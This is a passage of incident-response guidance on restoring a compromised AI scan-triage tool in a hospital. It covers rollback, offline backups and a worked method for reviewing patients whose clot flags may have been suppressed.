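Rollback can reopen old flaws, so the hospital might have to keep outside scans away from the server for a time. If no version passes the checks, the department stays on the manual worklist. Even after the tool is back, the supplier's tunnel should stay closed until the supplier passes the independent test in the contract.

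Saved versions must also be kept where an intruder can't reach them. Ireland's health service copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and its recovery sped up only after the attackers released the decryption key. PwC thought it highly likely that the service would have lost significant data without the key.

### Reviewing past patients

The Health Sector Coordinating Council tells hospitals to identify affected patients but gives no method. For the triage tool, the review period starts when the hospital installed the bad version or, if someone altered the tool after installation, at the last test it is known to have passed. The period ends when the PACS stopped using the tool's flags. The list of scans and flags should come from the PACS, because the intruder may have changed the server's own records.

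If the period is 30 days, there are 6,000 scans. Rerunning them all on the verified version at 1.5 minutes each takes 150 hours, or just over six days. If the flag rate had fallen from 10% to 7%, the rerun would find about 180 scans that should have been flagged. If the verified version uses the same model that the bad version was supposed to use, any score that differs by more than rounding points to an affected scan. If the supplier had also retrained the model, some of the differences will be due to the retraining.

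A radiologist has already read nearly all these scans, so most of the harm will come from delay. About 30 of the 180 would show clots if the lost flags were spread evenly between real clots and false alarms. A doctor reviews the patients with clots first, checking how long each scan waited, when treatment began and whether the patient got worse in between. A second radiologist then rereads the scans that the verified version flags but whose reports mention no clot, in case the missing flag influenced the first reading.

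The rerun can't find every affected patient, because even a normal tool misses about 12% of clots. The hospital should also search the reports for all clots found during the period, about 120 in this example, and look for unusually long waits. It needs to tell patients who were harmed, and may have to report their cases to the device regulator. If the intruder could write to the archive, the review has to start with the images. Staff could compare these directly with any original copies still on the CT scanners, so they should stop the scanners from deleting those copies as soon as the incident begins.
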